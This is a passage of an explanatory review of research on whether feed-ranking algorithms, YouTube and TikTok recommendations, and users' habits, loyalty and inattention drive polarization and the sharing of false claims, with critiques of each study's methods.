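People who saw 91% fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw 23% more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Anger and sadness also changed in surveys placed in the feed, but these changes had faded by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended.

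Both effects are small and imprecise, and it is odd that adding a few hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. Posts that agree with the reader's politics may have an unusually strong effect, or one of the estimates may be inaccurate. But feelings shifted in opposite directions in two separately randomized experiments, as predicted, which is unlikely to be chance.

Switching to a chronological feed did not measurably change affective polarization on Facebook, Instagram or X. Piccardi and colleagues suggest this is because the switch changes much of the feed at once, whereas their extension targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility.

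Time spent on X and rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly. Flagged posts also drew no more engagement than other political posts. This does not rule out that engagement-based ranking favours hostility, because X had already selected all these posts, largely for their predicted engagement. Hostile and civil posts selected this way would likely draw similar engagement, even if hostility had helped some of them get selected.

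### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, picked three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five rankers or to the platforms' usual feeds. The new rankings began in September or October 2024, depending on the ranker, and the final survey was in January 2025.

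| What the ranker did | Affective polarization | News knowledge | Minutes a day on Facebook | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | +0.041 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.028 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Replaced political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 | −0.46* | +0.36* |
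| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.019 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Added posts from 95 reliable news sources | −0.044* | −0.089 | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.024 | −0.37* | +0.32* |

(The columns for polarization and knowledge are in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.)

The team registered ten main outcomes in advance. With all five rankers combined, it found significant changes in affective polarization, time on the platforms and users' reported experiences, but not in news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. As part of the fall in polarization, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, though this change was significant only at the 10% level. People felt slightly warmer towards the other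 party and slightly cooler towards their own.

With ten outcomes, one result this strong could be due to chance. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, but the researchers compared them all with the same control group, so their agreement is only weak confirmation. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues is better support.

Stray and colleagues equate the effect with reversing about two and a half years of growth in American polarization. At the rate Allcott and colleagues cite, 0.021 standard deviations a year, it would reverse little more than one year of growth. Allcott and colleagues' own estimate for leaving Facebook was about the same size, though not statistically significant. The experiments that "found nothing" and the one that found an effect may therefore have measured the same small effect.

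A platform that adopted one of these rankers might see a larger change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X. Two of the rankers could only reorder posts that the platform had already selected.

Time on X rose by roughly a tenth, so its usual ranking evidently wasn't maximizing desktop use. Time on Facebook fell by about 7%. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing users' attention, which seems right for X but doubtful for Facebook. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those whose feeds gained news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

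Platforms could also rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this with Twitter posts that participants had rated. The simulated feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side, but it could also strengthen echo chambers, because people tend to want posts from their own side. Participants never used this feed, so its effect on them is unknown.

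### Less hostility, but fewer false beliefs?

Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings and did not ask whether participants believed anything false. Stray and colleagues came closer to measuring false beliefs by testing news knowledge. Each survey showed five recent headlines, two or three of which the researchers had made false, and participants marked each as true, false or unsure. None of the rankers significantly improved the scores, not even the one that added reliable news.

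That result is less informative than the one on polarization. Its margin of error was almost four times as wide, so the test could have missed an improvement of up to about 0.07 standard deviations. Most of the false headlines were ordinary news with the outcome reversed, such as a court ruling that Google was *not* an illegal monopoly. Someone who follows the news could recognise these and still believe false rumours about vaccines. The new rankers also seem to have lowered scores by 0.147 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

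Burton and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy more directly in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. Participants who saw posts selected by personalized, engagement-based ranking viewed those posts favourably, but formed more polarized and less accurate beliefs than participants under any of the other rules. Rules designed to promote agreement or accuracy only partly worked as predicted. The experiment shows that a ranking goal can affect the accuracy of people's beliefs, but it took place outside a working platform, so the effect could be much smaller in a real feed, where posts on unrelated topics are mixed in.

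Facebook's changes are better evidence about what users see. Misinformation in feeds fell when the company stopped counting the angry emoji when ranking posts, and untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell during the emergency measures of 2020. Neither episode shows whether users' beliefs became more accurate. The evidence that a different goal would reduce hostility comes from two field experiments with small effects, and there is no comparable evidence yet that it would reduce false belief.

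### When Facebook changed its goal for everyone

Facebook has also changed its ranking for all users at once several times. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) examined three of these changes. They obtained lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed, sampled a tenth of these pages and groups, and classified more than 180 million of their posts from 2012 to 2023 as political or not. For each change, they used a statistical model to project from the earlier trend what would have happened without it.

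After Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018, the share of posts that were political was 15.5% higher than projected over the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These increases are relative, so a 15.5% rise would take a share of 16% to about 18.5%. A 2016 change in favour of friends and family had no significant effect on the political share for two years, but was followed by a rise of up to 9.1% over four years. A 2021 change meant to reduce political content had no significant effect on the share.

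The number of political posts barely changed after the 2018 update, so the first-year rise implies about 13% fewer posts in total than projected, with the shortfall in non-political posts. Zaman and colleagues say that the update filtered these posts out of feeds. Their data can't show this, because they record everything that pages and groups published, including posts that Facebook ranked too low for anyone to see. The more natural explanation is that non-political pages published less, perhaps because the new ranking had cut their audience.

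For the same reason, the 2021 result does not show that the change failed. Facebook could have shown users much less politics while pages went on posting as before. The four-year figure for the 2018 update is also less reliable than the first-year one, because a pandemic and a presidential election happened during that period and the model's estimate could include their effects. The study is some evidence that a new goal can change the mix of material on a platform, including in ways the company did not intend. It did not measure whether the political posts were true.

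### Australia's opt-out

Australia has chosen to let users leave the ranked feed instead of telling platforms what to rank for. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) described the draft law that the government released in September 2026 as a move to "chronological defaults". The law that parliament passed on 25 November does not guarantee that the alternative feed will be chronological or that it will be the default.

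Users will get a pop-up box offering a choice of feed (Rintoul, *Social media laws*), rather than having ranked feeds off by default. Most experts would have preferred ranking to be something people had to ask for (Pearlman, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, 2026). Users will be able to make a feed of followed accounts their lasting default, but it may not be chronological because the plan leaves the order of posts open (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026).

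Users have not seen any change yet. The government has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law, which requires companies to prevent foreseeable serious harm. It is also consulting on rules that will specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. Breaching the wider duty can cost a company up to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

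The experiments suggest that showing posts in date order would make feeds calmer and increase the amount of news on X, and that people would probably spend less time on Facebook. They give little reason to expect less misinformation. On Facebook in 2020, date order increased exposure to untrustworthy sources, though Facebook has changed enough since then that the result might be different today. Date order also did not measurably change people's political attitudes on any of the platforms tested.

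The choice could matter more for new users, who will get the same notice. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on ranking on X led some people to follow accounts that stayed in their feeds afterwards. Someone who declines ranking from the first day would not pick up accounts this way. It is hard to guess how many will decline, since the people in that study who had already chosen the chronological feed were not typical users.

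The law could have the largest effect on TikTok, which relies most on recommendations, but the prediction is weakest there because none of the experiments described here included TikTok.

The government has mostly defended the measure on other grounds. The communications minister, Anika Wells, says in a transcript published by the Australian Department of Infrastructure that she is driven by "giving Australians more choice". The law could give people more choice without removing any falsehoods from their feeds.

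## Do video recommendations lead people to false and extreme content?

YouTube lists suggested videos beside the one that is playing and can start the top suggestion automatically. Critics say these suggestions lead people down a "rabbit hole", one step at a time, from ordinary videos to extreme or false ones.

This claim is right only if the recommendations are more extreme than what the viewer is already watching, the viewer follows them, and the shift continues over many videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish this from a filter bubble, in which the algorithm keeps offering videos that match the viewer's politics but do not become more extreme. Extreme videos are not always false, and most of the research classifies channels by their politics, so it is better evidence about extremism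 than about misinformation.

### Where the claim came from

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the idea famous in her New York Times essay *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018). After watching Donald Trump's rallies on YouTube for an article, she noticed the site recommending white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Hillary Clinton videos led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. In a passage quoted in CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018), she compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary, fatty food as its customers' tastes adjust. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions.

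Early audits had conflicting results. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 72 million comments and found that people who commented on milder channels often moved on to "alt-right" ones. The comments couldn't show whether recommendations caused that move. The team also collected over two million recommendations and, according to Liu and colleagues, found none leading directly from mainstream media to alt-right channels. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Ledwich and Zaitsev examined about 800 political channels and concluded that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral ones. But they simulated viewers who were not logged in, so the algorithm had little personal history to use.

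Yesilada and Lewandowsky's *Systematic review* (2022) counted seven studies of YouTube and extremism, six of which implicated the site's recommendations. One of the seven found that viewers could get from an anti-extremism video to an extremist one in two clicks, but this doesn't show how many do.

### YouTube's 2019 change

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or "could misinform users in harmful ways". Its examples were fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the 9/11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. To identify such videos, YouTube had people rate a sample and trained software on the ratings.

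Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported in June 2019 that views of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that by the autumn, Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to.

Outsiders have not verified either figure. If they are roughly right, YouTube's algorithm had been bringing these videos a good deal of their audience, and the company could reduce that audience substantially without deleting the videos. Most studies of what viewers saw began after this change, so they cannot show whether Tufekci was right in 2018.

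### How real viewers got there

One large study does cover the earlier period. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. They checked which page people had visited immediately before each political video.

| Previous page | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos | Centrist videos |
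|---|---|---|---|
| Another website | 41.3% | 33.7% | 40.2% |
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| A channel's page | 6.9% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Search | 6.4% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Other | 1.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The algorithm chooses both the suggestions beside a video and those on the homepage. If every view that followed either page came from a recommendation, recommendations would account for 44% of far-right views, 51% of left-leaning ones and 41% of centrist ones. That is a substantial share, but no larger for the far right than for ordinary political videos. (The far-right figure could be somewhat too low, because the records can misattribute a view when someone has several browser tabs open.)

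Far-right videos were also no more common late in a viewing session or in longer sessions, although they should have been if recommendations were pulling people towards extremes. About 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, which left little opportunity for successive recommendations to lead viewers to more extreme ones. This test would miss a slower drift over weeks or months, but the group that watched mainly far-right news stayed at about 0.05% of users. Far-right channels' share of viewing time did rise, from 0.17% to 0.30%.

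The browsing records did not include the recommendations people ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues collected those too for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), using a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed between July and December 2020. The researchers used experts' lists to identify 290 "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. The most prominent alternative channel was Joe Rogan's.

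Only 6% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of the views. Viewers also tended to have hostile attitudes beforehand. Among participants who had answered questions about sexism in 2018, the model predicted that those with the least sexist answers would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and those with the most sexist answers for 383 minutes.

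Outside links preceded 46.6% of views of extremist channels, but they also preceded 41.7% of views of mainstream news channels, so they mattered less than the study's title suggests.

Budak and colleagues cite this study as finding that only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels. But when someone was already watching an extremist channel, the figure was 41.1%. Videos from these channels made up 0.5% of all views, so the recommendations shown with them would account for about half of the 0.4% (0.5% × 41.1% = 0.2%). Most people who don't watch extremist channels would hardly ever see one recommended.

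Chen and colleagues also counted rabbit holes, using a strict definition. A view counted only if the viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel, the new channel was of a more extreme type than the last, and the viewer subscribed to no channels of that type. These views made up 0.01% of all video views and roughly 0.3% of views of alternative and extremist channels.

Still, about 3% of participants had at least one such experience within a few months, and 1% had one that ended at an extremist channel. One percent of the roughly 250 million Americans who use YouTube would be 2.5 million people. But in this sample it is only about a dozen, and one click doesn't make someone an extremist. The algorithm also recommended extremist channels to people who didn't subscribe to any. They received 55% of these recommendations and made 51% of the clicks on them, though each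 person saw few because they far outnumbered subscribers.

Subscriptions are also imperfect evidence of demand because, as the researchers acknowledge, some may have come from recommendations made before the 2019 change.

### Letting the algorithm take over

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the algorithm's influence from the viewer's own choices with automated accounts that copied real people:

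1. They took 120 consecutive videos from a real person's viewing history, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022.
2. Four accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about each.
3. One account went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three watched only recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, another picked at random from the first 30 suggestions there, and another picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
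4. The researchers scored every video by its channel's political leaning, from left to right, and compared the accounts:

gap = average score of the person's videos − average score of the recommended videos

For a right-wing viewer, the gap is positive if they watched more partisan videos than the algorithm alone would have supplied. If the gap were negative, the algorithm would be pushing them toward more partisan videos than they chose themselves.

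The experiment used 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. The gap was small for centrist viewers. It was positive for far-right viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material they had watched. In the comparison with the top suggestion, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so twenty would add 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation in the scores. A smaller test on far-left viewers gave similar results.

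The team also had accounts with a far-right viewing history start watching what a centrist person watched. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

The researchers conclude that recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role". This is strong evidence against one version of the rabbit hole, in which a passive viewer lets YouTube keep playing and ends up watching extreme videos, but weaker evidence about people who choose what to watch. The real viewers presumably found some of their 60 videos through recommendations. Suppose a homepage offers fourteen moderate videos and one extreme one. An account that picks at random will usually watch a moderate video, while a viewer who prefers extreme content will pick the extreme one. The method would attribute the difference to the viewer's preference, even though the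 algorithm had supplied the video.

Budak and colleagues rely heavily on this experiment and the two viewer studies when they rank audience demand above algorithms. Each of the three studies shares an author with their review, so the review is not independent confirmation of the findings.

### Why other automated accounts found drift

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts on political videos and had them follow YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. The share of suggestions from channels on lists of radical and conspiratorial sources rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell somewhat. About 36% of accounts came across at least one such suggestion. This is consistent with the low share at each step, because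 if accounts had an independent 2% chance of seeing one at each of 20 steps, about a third would see at least one.

The videos themselves barely became more partisan. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average for the most right-wing accounts rose from 0.77 to 0.79.

Three design choices explain much of the difference between this audit's results and those from the counterfactual bots. First, each account's history consisted only of 100 political videos from one part of the spectrum, each watched for 30 seconds. In Chen and colleagues' sample, by contrast, mainstream news, alternative and extremist channels together made up only about 7% of views, so YouTube had many other interests to draw on. Second, the accounts never declined a suggestion. Third, the audit compared later suggestions with earlier ones, not with what a person would have watched instead. Recommendations can therefore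 become slightly more extreme along the trail and still be milder than a committed viewer's own choices.

The audit's list of problematic channels was also broad, including socialists and religious conservatives alongside white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Still, the accounts had not watched these channels in training, so the algorithm did introduce them to something new. The audit supports the claim that following recommendations occasionally leads to a radical channel, but not that YouTube keeps recommending more and more extreme content.

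According to Chen and colleagues, other audits from after 2019 found that misinformation videos still led to similar ones on some subjects, but that such recommendations were rare overall.

### From watching to believing

Liu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube to test whether recommendations change opinions. In three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of real YouTube recommendations. A "balanced" list had two videos on each side of the issue. A "slanted" list had three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't. The slanted lists were more one-sided than YouTube's own recommendations, so the results don't depend on whether YouTube had already fixed its algorithm in 2019.

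The slanted lists changed what people watched. Conservatives, for example, chose liberal videos about 12 percentage points less often from slanted lists than from balanced ones. But opinions mostly stayed the same. The two exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

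A fourth experiment created an artificial rabbit hole. Some of its 1,032 participants watched videos on the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme, while others watched videos that stayed at the same level. The increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

Participants in the first three experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is long for such a study but very short compared with years of viewing. The researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons. People may be easier to persuade about an unfamiliar conspiracy theory than about the minimum wage, which most already have a view on.

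### TikTok, Shorts and Reels

Short-video feeds depend much less on subscriptions. They usually show one video at a time, which the viewer can only watch or swipe past. Research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) found that TikTok often amplifies a user's interests within 200 recommendations. The median user watches about 90 videos a day, so 200 recommendations take a little over two days.

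The most relevant recent audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), used 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. Each account with a definite stance on the flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics spent a day searching for videos that matched that stance, then scrolled through its feed for up to 15 days. A language model checked each video's description and transcript, and if the video suited the account's interests, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it.

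Many of the accounts also showed an interest in cooking. TikTok personalized their feeds more strongly towards cooking than towards the disputed subjects, except US politics, and it moved them away from vaccines and climate change in particular, rather than down a rabbit hole. But the videos on disputed subjects that did appear generally matched the account's stance, so an anti-vaccine viewer would see fewer videos about vaccines but also few corrections.

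The feeds drifted towards left-leaning videos on US politics. Pecher and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, including an audit during the 2024 presidential campaign in which TikTok pushed even accounts trained on left-leaning videos towards right-leaning ones. They suggest that political events may explain the change. Differences in method could also contribute. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that the results of such audits are hard to reproduce and quickly go out of date.

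What an audit finds depends heavily on how its automated accounts behave. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan videos was not enough to give accounts a political feed, so the researchers also had them search for political channels. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) points out that most earlier audits used TikTok's website instead of its phone app.

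YouTube Shorts recommendations seem to lead away from politics. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025), chains of recommendations that began with the South China Sea dispute or Taiwan's presidential election soon turned to entertainment. In *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) used captions generated from still images and also found that recommendations drifted from their starting topic. Neither study checked whether the videos were true.

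There is even less evidence on Instagram Reels. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) compares Reels with TikTok and Shorts, but it covers videos unsafe for children, not misinformation.

These audits give little support to the idea that short-video feeds generally lead people to extreme content. They also can't explain why a quarter of the TikTok posts in Science Feedback's European samples were false or misleading. A feed can contain many falsehoods from the first day without getting worse, and an audit that measures only change over time would miss them. A counterfactual-bot experiment on TikTok would need real people's viewing histories from the phone app, and fact-checkers would have to judge the videos themselves.

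## Why do people share false claims?

A recommendation algorithm can promote a false post only after somebody has written it, and users often spread posts further by sharing them. If people share falsehoods more readily than truths, misinformation could spread widely even in chronological feeds.

The best-known evidence is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which studied Twitter from its launch in 2006 to 2017. The researchers searched for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, traced each reply to the post it answered, and collected all the retweets of that post. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of an original post and its retweets, involving some 3 million people.

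Retweet chains that carried true stories rarely involved more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1% of those that carried false stories commonly involved between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to spread to 1,500 people. The users who spread false stories had fewer followers and were less active on Twitter, so well-connected users don't explain the gap. After the researchers controlled for such differences, a false story was still 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one.

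Twitter didn't introduce ranking until 2016, so its users saw a chronological feed for most of these years. Ranking therefore can't be the main reason for the gap. It may have contributed at the end, since one of the peaks in false rumours came in late 2016.

Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that people share false claims partly because they are novel. For about 5,000 users, they compared the rumours each user retweeted with the posts that user could have seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours resembled those earlier posts less than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust than replies to true ones. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove that novelty causes retweets. They had removed automated accounts before the main analysis, and when they put those accounts back, true and false stories spread faster by about the same amount.

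### Doubtful stories and large cascades

Fact-checkers don't pick stories at random, so their choices could have produced the result. To check this, three students judged 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the results were nearly identical. But the researchers had found these cascades with software that detects rumours. The "true" stories in both samples were mostly claims that might have been false, so the study can't show that falsehoods spread further than ordinary news reports.

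Counting by cascade may also understate how far true stories spread. True rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades, and a story that thousands of people post independently can reach a large audience without a long chain of retweets. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true ones got more shares per rumour than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues discount it because it was smaller and ended before false news increased after 2013.

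The original paper reported that false stories spread to more people than true ones, and in deeper and broader patterns. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed the data by comparing true and false cascades of similar size, and the differences in shape almost vanished. True and false stories seem to spread in much the same way, except that people are more likely to pass on the false ones.

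A moderate difference in how likely people are to retweet a story can make a large difference to how far it spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who posts or retweets a true story prompts 0.5 further retweets on average, while a false story prompts 0.85, or 70% more. On average, 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 people then share the true story and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 share the false one. That is more than three times as many people, even if ranking doesn't favor the false story.

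### Inattention and loyalty

One explanation is that people don't think about accuracy when they share. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe this with a formula, which in simplified form is:

appeal of sharing = sum of (attention × importance × characteristic), over all the post's characteristics

Attention to a characteristic of a post is 1 if the person considers it and 0 if they don't. Suppose someone gives a post 2 points if it helps their party and subtracts 3 if it is false. If they consider both, a false post that helps their party scores −1 and they don't share it. If they consider only politics, it scores 2 and they share it, even though they care just as much about accuracy.

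In experiments that Pennycook, Rand and colleagues published in 2021, some participants judged whether headlines were accurate and others said whether they would share them. Only 15.7% of Republicans thought it was true that over 500 "migrant caravaners" had been arrested with suicide vests, but 51.1% would consider sharing the story. In a further experiment, some participants rated each headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the team attributed 51.2% of decisions to share false headlines to inattention and 33.1% to people not realising that the headlines were false, which leaves about 16% made by people who knew they were false.

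This method attributes every share that the accuracy question prevented to inattention, even if some participants only wanted to look careful in front of researchers. A field experiment on Twitter avoided that problem because the users didn't know they were in a study. The researchers sent private messages to 5,379 users who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two partisan sites that publish misleading material, and asked them to judge the accuracy of one non-political headline. Over the next 24 hours, the users shared news from somewhat more trustworthy sources. The experiment was too small to show whether the effect lasted longer.

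Such prompts widened the gap between how often people shared true and false headlines by 72% across the team's 20 American survey experiments, which had 26,863 participants. The gap was often small to begin with. If people share 30% of true headlines and 25% of false ones, a 72% increase widens the gap from 5 percentage points to 8.6.

A second explanation is political loyalty. Pennycook and Rand report that whether a headline suits people's politics predicts whether they will share it much better than whether it is true, although truth is the better predictor of whether they judge it accurate. Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) linked survey answers from about 2,300 American Twitter users to what they had shared, and found that those who most hated their political opponents were the most likely to share fake news. This correlation doesn't show that hatred caused the sharing, but the study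 did measure real behaviour.

The effect of accuracy prompts is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation, in which partisans knowingly share lies, because a reminder would not stop people who already knew the claims were false. But loyalty and inattention can both contribute to the same decision. Someone who cares about accuracy may want to share a story out of loyalty, and do so because they aren't thinking about whether it is true.

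### Habit and reward

*Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) proposes habit as a third explanation. Likes and comments reward people for sharing, and after enough repetition, people share when they see the familiar layout of a post, without thinking about the consequences. The researchers showed Facebook users 16 headlines, each with a share button, and asked them how automatically they shared news. In the first three of the four studies, people with stronger habits shared more headlines of every kind. The most habitual 15% of participants accounted for 30–40% of the false headlines shared.

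The paper also claims that habitual sharers are much worse at telling true headlines from false ones when they share, and that asking them to consider accuracy doesn't help. Transparent Replications' *Report #12* (2025), a review by a group that checks psychology research, found serious problems with both claims in the second study. The statistical method could make people who share little look more discerning than people who share a lot, even when both make equally good choices. With a measure that avoids this, people with the strongest possible habits made good decisions only 3.6 percentage points less often than those with the weakest. The study's own chart showed that habitual sharers shared fewer false headlines after judging accuracy (22% instead of 30%). Ceylan and colleagues reply that they have since replicated the results many times. Allowing for this criticism, habit still predicts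 how much people share, but only slightly predicts how well they choose.

The reviewers found fewer problems in the fourth study, which tested the effect of rewards. Across 80 headlines, one group earned points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, another earned points for the opposite, and a third earned none. All three groups then saw 16 new headlines without rewards.

| Earlier reward | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | False headlines as a proportion of all shared |
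|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 38% |
| For spreading falsehoods | 54% | 33% | 38% |
| For spreading truths | 66% | 24% | 27% |

People who had earned points for sharing false headlines later shared more headlines, both true and false, but the proportion that were false was no higher than in the unrewarded group. Rewarding accuracy raised the proportion of true headlines, entirely because people shared more of them. The experiment lasted a single session, so it provides little evidence about habits formed over years.

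Other experiments suggest that rewards affect what people share. In *Tokenization of social media engagements*, people were about nine percentage points more likely to share misinformation when engagement with their posts earned them tokens. The effect fell to about four points when they could also lose tokens for sharing misinformation. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* reports six experiments with 951 people, in which making social rewards depend on accuracy improved the mix of true and false claims they shared. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, people will even spread claims they know are false if they expect social rewards.

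If rewards drive sharing, platforms bear some of the responsibility. Other users supply the likes, but platforms choose to display the counts and let people share a post with a tap or two. Their ranking also affects how many people see a post and could like it. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, want platforms to add a "Trust" button so that accurate but dull posts can earn a reward too. Their evidence for the button comes mainly from simulated versions of Facebook. This explanation points to platforms' overall design more than their ranking, because a chronological feed with a like button would also reward people for sharing popular falsehoods.

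### Outrage

Outrage is one reason people share some posts more than others. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than a million Facebook links, about 44,500 tweets, and two experiments with 1,475 people. Links from untrustworthy sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy ones. Outrage increased sharing of misinformation at least as much as sharing of reliable news, and people were more willing to share outrageous misinformation without reading it first.

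Critics of engagement-based ranking assume that false posts are often more provocative than true ones. McLoughlin and colleagues' data suggest that this is true, at least when researchers judge whether a post is false by its source. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* found a similar pattern on Twitter, where false rumours contained more words associated with disgust, fear and surprise.

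Outrage may also make accuracy prompts less effective. Someone who shares an infuriating story about a politician may mainly want to show which side they are on, and the story can do that whether or not it is true.

### A few thousand people

Most people rarely share false news. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched Twitter accounts to 664,391 registered American voters. During the 2020 election, 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, accounted for 80% of the fake news the group shared. These "supersharers" were disproportionately women, older people and registered Republicans. They seem to have shared this much by persistently retweeting by hand, not by using automation.

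This is a problem for explanations based on the psychology of the average person. If supersharers were as common among survey participants as in this group of voters, Ceylan and colleagues' second study, with 839 participants, would have included two or three. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they can't tell whether their surveys include supersharers. If accuracy prompts halved the sharing of fake news by everyone except supersharers, the total would fall by only 10%.

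Headline experiments also can't reproduce this concentration. In Ceylan and colleagues' first two studies, everyone saw only eight false headlines, so the top 15% could not outshare the rest by as much as they would on a real platform.

Habit is a plausible explanation for supersharers' behavior, since they retweet so much, but a committed activist could retweet just as much on purpose. Nobody has yet run the headline experiments on a large group of supersharers.

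The result also seems to conflict with Vosoughi and colleagues' finding that people who spread false stories were less active than those who spread true ones, but the two studies measure different things. Vosoughi and colleagues counted everyone who joined a fact-checked cascade equally, however rarely they shared. The other study added up links to fake news sites, so the heaviest sharers dominate the total. A rumour can spread through many ordinary users who each retweet it once, while a few thousand people post most of the links to fake news sites.

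### Separating choice from ranking

On a live platform, popular posts tend to both appear near the top of the feed and show high like counts, which makes it hard to tell what attracted a user. To separate the effects of position and popularity, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, showed 204 Americans lists of ten news articles in September 2026, randomizing the order independently of the displayed numbers of likes and shares. The top article got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. The article with the most likes got 21%, and the one with the fewest got 7.2%.

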